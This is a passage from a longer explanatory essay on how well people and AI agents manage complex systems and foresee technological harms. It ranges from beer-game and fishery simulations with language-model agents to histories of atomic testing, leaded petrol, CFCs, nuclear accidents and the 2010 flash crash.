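Dörner said in 1983 that intelligence did not explain why some participants did better than others. *Complex Problem Solving*, a later review he co-wrote, credits the successful mayors of Lohhausen with staying calm and switching easily between analysing details and seeing the whole. But the 48 mayors were students, who differ less in intelligence than the public does, which makes any correlation with performance smaller. With so few participants, the margin of error on a correlation is also nearly 0.3 either way, so Dörner could easily have missed a modest effect.

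*Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and success at controlling complex simulations. Squaring this gives 0.19, so differences in intelligence account for about a fifth of the variation in success. If both intelligence and success follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would do better on the same simulation about 64% of the time, and someone more intelligent than 84% of people could expect to do better than about 67% of them.

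The correlation is about twice as large as the one in Tetlock and Mellers' forecasting tournament. Intelligence may help more with controlling a system than with forecasting, though the tournament results probably understate how much intelligence matters.

Part of the correlation may come from how researchers now measure control. It was strongest for newer tests, which use several small artificial systems instead of one large one such as Lohhausen. Some of the researchers who developed these tests argue in *When Less Is Less* that solving a series of simple problems is not the same as solving a complex one. A short puzzle with a few variables also resembles an intelligence test, which could help explain why the same people do well at both.

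Training sometimes helps too. *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection* describes an experiment in which people fought simulated wildfires. During a break, some of them answered three questions about what they understood, what they didn't understand and what they would do differently. This group then did better than people who had no such help or who spent the break on an unrelated task. Dörner's team had also trained some of the mayors of Lohhausen, with less impressive results.

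These studies did not compare intelligence, training and information within the same simulation, so they can't show which helps most. In the beer game, the average team could have cut its costs by 90% with a rule that anyone who can add and subtract could follow, though finding the rule may take more intelligence.

### AI systems that play the beer game

AI agents now achieve lower costs than students in the beer game, but their results vary widely between runs. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models play all four roles for 25 weeks. They ran each set-up 30 times and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students. Without special help, agents using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the student teams, and agents using Alibaba's small Qwen-3 4B model had costs 77%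 lower. With shared information and spending limits, the best set-up had costs 80% lower.

The results differed even though the customers, instructions and rules were identical in every run. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of the costs as a percentage of the average.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
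| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

Newer models incurred much lower costs on average than older ones, but their results were not clearly steadier. Upgrading from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%, and upgrading from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick cut them by 82%. Variation between runs was 13–46% for the older models and about the same for the newer ones. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Microsoft's Phi-4 also broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. None of these models was among the strongest by the time the paper appeared in May 2026, so the results may not hold for the strongest models.

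Small differences between runs grew when several agents interacted. The retailer's orders varied little, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. The differences also increased from week to week, because an unusual order changes a player's stock, which affects every later order. Both patterns appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the agents were creating the disturbance themselves.

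Long and colleagues tried to reduce the variation in the agents' orders by sampling up to 100 answers for each order and choosing the most common. This failed, and they concluded that the variation was not mainly random noise. The models tended to overreact to unfilled orders and neglect beer in transit, much as Sterman's players had, and choosing the most common answer doesn't correct a mistake that a model usually makes.

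Limiting each agent's spending to a fixed budget, based on twice the total customer demand, worked better. For Qwen-3 4B, this cut the average cost by 22%, the variation from 26% to 12% and the highest cost by 45%. The limit prevented panic buying without anyone having to predict when an agent would panic, which is evidence against step 3. But whoever set the limit had to know roughly how much customers would buy.

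Telling every agent what customers were ordering that week reduced costs for all the models tested. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the more advanced models did worse with this extra information than with the current week's figure alone.

Training brought the largest improvement. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play many simulated games and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and its worst run cost 1,353, less than its average before training. Training a separate model for each role produced worse results than no training. They attribute this to each model learning to reduce only its own costs, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the successful version also judged each decision by the player's own costs. The successful version differed in pooling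 the experience of all four roles in one shared model.

### Longer tasks and shared resources

AI agents have made similar mistakes in other simulated businesses. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave agents $500 each to run a simulated vending machine for several months. In their results from early 2025, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200, while the single human tester finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with less than $500. All the models sometimes misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant tasks from which they rarely recovered.

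Shared resources are harder to manage, because one agent's restraint achieves little if the others keep taking more. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested this in 2024 with five AI agents who fished in the same lake. The fish left at the end of each month doubled, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. If the agents each took ten tonnes a month from a full lake, the remaining 50 tonnes would always grow back to 100. If they each took 15 tonnes, the remaining 25 would grow back to only 50, and the same catch the next month would empty the lake. All but the strongest models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to one another.

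Those models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. People also find this kind of task hard, even without competitors. When Erling Moxnes asked people in 1998 to manage a simulated fish stock that nobody had fished before, 74% bought too many boats.

### Whether cleverness makes mistakes harder to correct

Cleverness could even hurt if it made people better at defending their mistakes. The best-known evidence for this is an experiment in which Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from a made-up medical trial. In the table, 223 of the 298 patients who used a skin cream got better, as did 107 of the 128 who did not use it. More patients recovered with the cream, but their recovery rate was lower (75% versus 84%), so the correct conclusion was that patients did worse with it. Most people got this wrong, but those who were good with numbers were more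 likely to get it right.

Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. Those who were good with numbers were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't. The gap was 25 points for those who were bad with numbers. Kahan and colleagues suggested that people use their ability selectively, accepting a quick answer they like but checking one they dislike.

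Even if this is right, numerical skill did not make people worse at reading the table. It helped them mainly when they welcomed the correct answer, so the gap between the political camps widened.

Larger replications have cast doubt on the finding. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues, published in 2021, found little support for it. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative sample of Americans. People may still favour conclusions that suit them, but these experiments provide no good evidence that clever people do so more. Participants also didn't have to live with the consequences of a wrong answer, as managers of a simulated town must. Sterman's players faced the consequences and still blamed the customers, but he did not test whether more intelligent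 players were more likely to do so.

### What simulated worlds leave out

Among 158 employees who ran a simulated clothing company, those who did well also tended to get better ratings from their supervisors at work. Sterman found the pattern of the beer game in American industry too. Between 1947 and 1987, the output of raw materials varied by about 10% around its trend and the output of consumer goods by about 6%. He suggested that this happens because managers cannot see what their competitors have ordered or started to build, not because they forget their own orders. An industry as a whole can therefore overreact even if every company keeps careful records.

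Simulations are much less informative about new technologies. Sterman could calculate how well his teams should have done because he knew every rule of the game and they never changed. No one can calculate a similar benchmark for managing AI or genetic engineering, because inventions change the rules while people are still learning them.

A simulation also contains only the side effects its programmers thought of. Tanaland can therefore test whether people notice that groundwater is running out, but not whether they would notice a kind of harm nobody has yet imagined.

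## The historical record of technological harms foreseen and prevented

Unlike a simulation, history includes harms that nobody had imagined. It is also a longer record than von Neumann's handful of forecasts. Each case below covers whether anyone foresaw the harm and whether anyone prevented it.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, physicists planning the first atomic bomb wondered whether it could set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they collide hard enough to fuse. If a bomb made the air so hot that fusion released energy faster than the air lost it, the reaction could spread around the planet. The physicists discussed the problem at a meeting in Berkeley that summer. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present. Bethe soon found reasons to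 think a fire was impossible, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. James Conant, the president of Harvard, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

The fullest surviving account of the calculation is a Los Alamos report that Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote in August 1946, after the first test, so it doesn't prove exactly what anyone knew beforehand. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot electrons would radiate away. Because air is so transparent to this radiation, the radiated energy would escape instead of keeping the air hot.

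When they didn't know a number, they used the most dangerous plausible value. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed that every collision that was hard enough caused a reaction. This gave each nucleus a target area of 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In experiments that fired smaller particles at nitrogen, the target area had never been larger than about an eighth of a barn. They also assumed that each reaction released as much energy as the most energetic one likely to occur.

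Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. A bomb would have to split well over a thousand tonnes of uranium to heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature, whereas the Hiroshima bomb split less than a kilogram. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started".

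Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less confident in their last paragraph, where they wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". A few months earlier, before the first underwater test, the physicist Percy Bridgman had objected more generally that even the best human mind lacks the imagination to foresee what might happen in completely new territory. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reexamined the problem and concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. To ignite, the oceans would need 20 times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

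Bridgman's worry can be put as a formula, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg did in 2010. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if a safety argument is sound, *q* the chance that the argument is unsound, and *r* the chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is

(1 − *q*)*p* + *qr*.

If *p* is one in a billion, *q* one in a thousand and *r* one in a hundred, the total is about one in 100,000, or ten thousand times *p*. When the calculated risk is very small, the total depends mostly on how often experts make serious mistakes.

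### Castle Bravo

Scientists from the same laboratory made such a mistake eight years later. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the predicted yield as 6 megatons. The bomb released 15 megatons, a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

The fuel was a compound of deuterium and lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, another form of hydrogen, which fuses easily with deuterium. But only 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and the rest was lithium-7. The usual explanation for the surprise is that the designers left out a reaction in which a fast neutron splits lithium-7 into helium, tritium and a slower neutron. The tritium then fuses and releases another fast neutron, which can split more lithium-7 in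 an amplifying feedback loop.

They knew that tritium mattered, since Konopinski had suggested it as a fuel at the Berkeley meeting, but nobody had good measurements of how much of it lithium-7 would produce. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) describes a paper that happened to appear on the day of the test. That paper's estimate was about a seventh of the modern value, though it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. Los Alamos had worked out its own estimate by July, mostly from existing measurements.

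It is less clear that the yield surprised everyone. Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that the designers expected 4 to 8 megatons, so the result was almost double their maximum. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, cite a message of 18 February 1954 in which the designers gave the test commanders an upper limit for safety planning, and say that people thought 15 megatons was possible. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had aircraft keep a distance based on an even higher figure. Kunkle and Ristvet's account is more convincing because it cites the original messages, although both worked for agencies that inherited the weapons programme.

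Most of the harm came from a separate mistake about fallout. Many planners expected the explosion to carry much of its radioactive debris into the stratosphere, where it would stay until it was no longer dangerous. A 10.4-megaton test in 1952 had seemed to confirm this, because searchers could account for only about 5% of the debris. For Bravo, the planners therefore assumed that dangerous fallout would come only from a column 15 miles wide that stopped at the base of the stratosphere. They added generous safety margins by assuming that fallout would last 12 hours instead of six, including smaller particles than before, and allowing for the debris to spread more widely as it drifted.

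The margins didn't help because the planners were wrong about the shape of the fallout's source. Ten minutes after the explosion, the top of the cloud was 75 miles wide, and grains of coral up to half a millimetre across were falling out of it. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout reached Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation, as did the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

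Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the fallout would have reached the inhabited islands even if the yield had been as predicted. A 7-megaton test that April also produced a huge cloud, 45 miles wide after ten minutes. This is good evidence that the islands would still have been contaminated, but not that the doses would have been as high. Kunkle and Ristvet also reject the popular story, started by the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the wind changed unexpectedly. The forecast for the important winds was off by only about ten degrees, a normal error.

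A scientist named Plank noticed the real danger in July 1953, reporting possible fallout from the top of the 1952 cloud. The planners calculated that particles falling at the usual 5,000 feet an hour would take more than 12 hours to come down from the stratosphere, and would be fairly harmless by then. They dismissed the danger because they expected the particles to be smaller and slower than they were.

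Similar experts succeeded with the atmosphere and failed with Bravo partly because the two problems needed different kinds of answer. To rule out a fire, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that losses exceeded gains, so they could replace each unknown number with its worst value. To predict Bravo's yield, the designers had to include every important reaction and get each one about right. Ogle did better when he planned for an upper limit instead of the most likely yield. The fallout planners also used pessimistic numbers, but they put them into the wrong model. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could have made a similar mistake, and they admitted that the air might burn in some less simple way. Their conclusion is more secure today mainly because other physicists have checked it.

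### Leaded petrol

People foresaw the harm from leaded petrol and let it happen. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and in October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, warned that lead dust would build up along busy streets. Leaded petrol still went on sale in February 1923.

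In October 1924 five workers died at a New Jersey refinery that was making the lead additive for petrol, and dozens more fell ill, some with hallucinations. The company that sold the additive suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General held a conference. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

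The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which had about seven months to investigate leaded petrol. Its researchers examined 252 drivers, garage workers and other men in Ohio and found no clear cases of poisoning from the fuel. In January 1926 the committee announced that there were no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that wider use over many years might cause harm that so short a study could not detect, and recommended further research. The government did very little for the next four decades. Most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory depended on money from the companies that made and sold the lead additive.

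Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in the body and is harmless below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this by estimating that Americans had about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored lower on intelligence tests, even though none had obvious symptoms.

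By then the United States had begun to reduce the use of leaded petrol, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which car makers had started fitting to meet other pollution rules. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. The country banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, almost 99 years after Clark's warning.

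Leaded petrol probably killed enough people to count as a catastrophe. The United Nations often cites an estimate that ending its use prevents about 1.2 million early deaths a year, though the figure is very rough. But the pessimists' conclusion concerns harms that nobody foresees, and Henderson had already predicted this one, so better forecasting would have added little. Regular blood tests of ordinary city residents, which were possible in the 1920s, might have shown within a few years that he was right.

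### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Midgley's other famous invention, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), also caused worldwide harm, but this time nobody foresaw it. Early refrigerators used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a family if they leaked. In 1928 Midgley's team identified CFCs as a replacement because they are neither poisonous nor flammable. Midgley demonstrated this in 1930 by inhaling some and breathing it out to extinguish a candle. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans and foam.

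CFCs are safe to breathe because they hardly react with anything, and for the same reason they last for decades in the air. James Lovelock, a British scientist, detected them over the Atlantic in the early 1970s and wrote that they posed "no conceivable hazard". In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a hazard that they had conceived. CFCs slowly drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of that light:

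Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to repeat the cycle tens of thousands of times, which is the kind of amplification described in step 1. Molina and Rowland worked this out from basic chemistry before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. They could do this partly because other researchers had already been studying whether supersonic aircraft and the space shuttle would damage the ozone layer.

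The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2–4% as chemists revised their measurements. The best available science had therefore become less worrying shortly before British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the springtime ozone above their station in Antarctica had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this hole in the ozone layer, because the models left out the reactions that turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone, which take place on ice particles in polar clouds. Experts had missed a reaction, as they had with Bravo, but this time the result was a regional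 loss that people could measure and respond to before it became much worse.

In September 1987, while researchers were still flying through the ozone hole to confirm its cause, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use by 1998. As the evidence improved, governments tightened the agreement in 1990 and again in 1992, when developed countries agreed to stop producing CFCs by 1996. These steps were close to the many small, correct decisions that von Neumann proposed as a remedy. Countries have now eliminated over 99% of the substances the agreement controls, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025).

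The ozone layer is recovering slowly, but the size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to that recovery. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992 (IT-Online, *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992*, 2025). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and the seventh largest in 48 years (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). Its average area was 25 million square kilometres (Rediff, *Ozone Layer Healing*, 2026), compared with 18.7 million the year before. Government scientists attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of winds that keeps the air over Antarctica cold and isolated.

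The amount of ozone-destroying chemicals in the air is a better measure, because it hardly depends on the weather. IT-Online reports that it has fallen over Antarctica by about a third since around 2000, relative to its level before the hole appeared. Scientists estimate that without that reduction, the 2026 hole would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger. The 2025 and 2026 holes differed by more than that, so seeing the recovery from the hole's size takes many years of data. In the latest projections, ozone over Antarctica returns to its 1980 level in the late 2060s or the 2070s.

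People prevented most of the harm but not all of it. UNIAN's *Озоновий шар відновлюється* (2025) reports that Laura Revell, an atmospheric scientist in New Zealand, estimates the ozone layer would have been almost completely destroyed by mid-century if emissions had continued at the rates of the 1970s and 1980s. A 2009 simulation led by Paul Newman of NASA found a slower loss of about two-thirds by 2065. Either loss would have been disastrous for human health and crops.

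### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that societies face a dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the earlier inequality, this means that the response delay *d* grows as a technology spreads, so a warning that would be early enough in the technology's second year may be too late in its thirtieth.

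| Harm | Technology in use from | Early warning | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | 1945 | 1942 | Calculations before the first test |
| Bravo's fallout | 1954 | 1953 | Evacuation of islanders, two to three days after the test |
| Lead poisoning from petrol | 1923 | 1922 | US phase-out from the 1970s |
| Ozone loss from CFCs | 1930 | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |

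Leaded petrol fits the dilemma only in part. Clark gave his warning before sales began, and in 1925 the product was off the market. The government could have kept it off at little cost, since most drivers had never used it and blending alcohol into petrol also reduced knocking. But although people knew in 1925 that large doses killed workers, proof that small doses harmed children came only in the 1970s, when most cars ran on leaded petrol and refineries had to change their equipment to do without it.

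CFCs fit only the first half of the dilemma well. They were on sale for over 40 years before anyone knew of the danger. By 1974 they were in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world, yet developed countries almost stopped producing them within 22 years. It helped that only a few companies made CFCs and that those companies could sell the replacements. An entrenched technology is easier to change when it has a good substitute and few producers.

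The Collingridge dilemma is no guide to the risk of igniting the atmosphere, because nobody could have waited to see whether it happened. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose effects show up quickly and which are cheap to change if they turn out badly, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. His criteria would have counted against CFCs even in 1930, if anyone had considered what happens to a gas that lasts for decades.

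### How often warnings are wrong

If governments acted on every warning, they would sometimes ban harmless things. The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, collected histories of environmental and health hazards in two volumes, published in 2001 and 2013. In most of them, people had good warnings and did nothing for years. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency also looked for cases in which precautions had turned out to be unnecessary, but found none strong enough to include in the first volume. One candidate was the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. This case is hard to judge because programmers spent years fixing the fault beforehand.

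Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner's chapter on false alarms, in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, examines 88 cases that critics had described as unnecessary regulation, according to Irish Environment. Only four met the chapter's definition of a false alarm. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists were still unsure about it, or nobody had regulated it.

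One of the four was swine flu. After a soldier died of it in New Jersey in 1976, the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a pandemic that never came. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all.

BusinessGreen's *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'* took the second volume to show that early alarms about new technologies are "rarely false". The study of 88 cases can't show that, because it covered only alarms that critics had complained about. Measuring how often warnings are wrong would require a list of all warnings, including the many that people ignored and then forgot when nothing happened.

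Suppose scientists issue 1,000 warnings about new products, 50 of which are correct, and that every real harm receives a warning. A historian who studied 20 of the real harms would find an early warning in every case, even though 95% of the warnings were false. Acting on the warnings might still be sensible, because if one in 20 is correct, precautions pay on average when the harm would cost more than 20 times as much as preventing it. That is a good reason to take cheap precautions, such as blood tests, more readily than expensive ones, such as bans.

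Acting on a false alarm can also increase a real danger. Before the Bravo test, the task force's weather officer, Commander Pate, suggested that a large explosion might set off a typhoon. To avoid such "home-made" weather, he wanted the test planners to worry less about whether winds would blow the fallout away from inhabited islands. He was confident that most of the debris would stay in the stratosphere. Taking his advice would have meant relaxing a rule that protected the islands from fallout. Scientists rejected his typhoon theory, and a study of the 1954 tests found no significant effect on the weather.

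### Hindsight, missing cases and luck

Warnings look clearer in hindsight. Henderson's prediction about leaded petrol seems obviously right today, but in 1926 nobody had shown that exhaust fumes were poisoning the public, and an official could reasonably have doubted it. The four decades in which the government hardly investigated are much harder to excuse. The European Environment Agency asked contributors to its first volume to judge decisions by what people knew at the time, edie reports. This reduces hindsight bias in the judgements but not in the choice of cases, which the agency made knowing the outcomes.

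These histories therefore cannot show what share of technological harms people foresee or prevent. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons II chapter 1 introduction* says that people ignored warnings in most of the report's cases. Successes are easier to overlook, because a harm that never happens leaves little to study. One success that historians do remember is the US refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Very few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration repeatedly refused to approve the drug in 1960 and 1961. She had not foreseen the birth defects, but she thought the manufacturer had not shown the drug to be safe, and the rules let her refuse it for that reason. Her decision is strong evidence against step 3.

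Survivorship bias is a much more serious problem for the worst harms than for harms such as lead poisoning, which leave plenty of people to record them. If the first atomic test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would be alive to write about it. Anyone who writes a history of the test therefore lives in a world that survived, whether the risk was one in a billion or one in two. That survival is no evidence that the physicists were right about the risk, so their case depends on the calculation and the later checks.

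Luck also affects which disasters appear in the record. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine does. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might have built its refrigerants around bromine instead. He thought this would have caused a global, year-round ozone hole by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it. Nobody in 1930 chose chlorine to protect the ozone layer, so preventing the harm took luck as well as science.

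The main reason to doubt these cases as a guide to the future is that most of the harms grew slowly. CFC emissions grew by roughly 10% a year before 1974, doubling about every seven years. At that rate, under the simple control equation, a response can arrive up to ten years late and still work. The American ban on CFC spray cans took four years, well within that limit, and helped to stop the growth. A harm that doubled every four months would have grown about 4,000-fold in those four years.

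Bravo's fallout was the only fast harm among the four, and the response came too late. The fallout reached Rongelap within five hours, but the Navy took about two days to evacuate the residents. Failures that unfold in minutes leave no time for an evacuation. In 1946, before two much smaller tests at Bikini, the Navy had moved the people of Rongelap to another atoll as a precaution. If it had done so again in 1954, they would have been safe from the initial fallout even without a correct forecast of the cloud.

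## Accident reports from fast, tightly coupled systems

When a failure spreads within minutes or hours, people have little time to notice and correct it. The best-known theory of such failures comes from Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents no matter how carefully people design and run them.

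Perrow thought this was true of systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that failures in different parts can combine in ways nobody planned for and operators cannot understand at the time. Tight coupling means that there is little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading between parts. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a class can wait a week if the lecturer falls ill. An assembly line is tightly coupled but fairly simple, because everyone can see where it has stopped. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

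At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve and a misleading light, both ordinary faults, together misled trained operators for hours. After some pumps stopped, a relief valve opened to let pressure out of the reactor but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. Other instruments seemed to show too much water in the reactor, so the operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

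Perrow warned that adding safety devices may not help, because each one can interact with the rest of the system. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, engineers added metal plates late in construction as a safety measure. In 1966 one came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

A simple calculation shows when another device stops being worthwhile. Suppose a plant has one emergency a year, and each safety device has an independent 1% chance of failing when it is needed. Suppose each device also has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing an accident itself. With *n* devices, the yearly risk is about

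0.01^*n* + 0.00001*n*.

The risk of an accident is 120 in a million with two devices, 31 in a million with three and 40 in a million with four, so adding the fourth device makes the plant more dangerous. Real backups are often less useful than in this calculation because they fail together, as when one flood disables all the emergency generators.

### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations. Their staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported mistakes without fear of punishment. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their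 rank.

On one carrier, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land while the crew searched for the tool, and commended him the next day. Nobody had to predict which aircraft the tool would damage, so this is a small piece of evidence against step 3 of the pessimists' argument, that preventing a harm requires foreseeing it.

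Neither theory is easy to test. Perrow gave no scale for measuring complexity or coupling, so after an accident it is easy to conclude that the system had plenty of both. Unavoidable accidents can also be very rare. If each of 400 reactors has a one in 10,000 chance of a meltdown each year, the world should expect one about every 25 years, and a few decades without one would not show that meltdowns are avoidable. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good records, and some of these may have been lucky.

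The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he described how a guard in Minnesota during the Cuban missile crisis mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order to launch fighters armed with nuclear weapons, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan thought such close calls favoured Perrow, but an optimist can reply that people caught the mistake every time.

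The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that few accidents fit Perrow's theory, and that more familiar failings explain even Three Mile Island. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They were luckier, because their reactor was running at low power and they found the fault sooner. An engineer at the company that built both reactors then warned colleagues that operators needed new instructions, but no new instructions reached Three Mile Island. The engineer had foreseen this kind of accident more than a year before it happened there. Hopkins's explanation is convincing for this case, though it doesn't show that every such accident has a forerunner.

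### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets can fail much faster than nuclear plants. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and share trading, wrote the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. Its summary, reprinted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), describes the events almost second by second.

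The crash began in the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and the value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini had fallen by more than half since the morning.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund's program starts selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
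| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought some of these contracts, start selling too, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders buy and sell over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers halt trading in the E-mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
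| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling while prices are rising |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The fund had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, so they passed the contracts on, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

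To see how strong this feedback could be, suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times in the next minute. The program's sales then settle at

900/(1 − 0.09*k*)

contracts a minute. That is about 990 when *k* is 1, about 1,640 when *k* is 5, and 9,000 when *k* is 10. If *k* is more than about 11, sales keep growing until something else stops them.

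This feedback did not require a malfunction. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade and found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the previous three days. The crash came from ordinary programs interacting, much as Perrow's theory predicts.

### Five seconds without trading

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped the fall in the E-mini without forecasting it. Its computers paused trading whenever a chain of automatic sales was about to move the price by more than six points, or about 0.6%, whatever started it. For five seconds traders could place, change or cancel orders, but not trade. An auction then set a new price. Duffy (2010), testifying for the exchange, told the US Senate that the E-mini reopened at 1,056.75 and reached 1,097 within three minutes.

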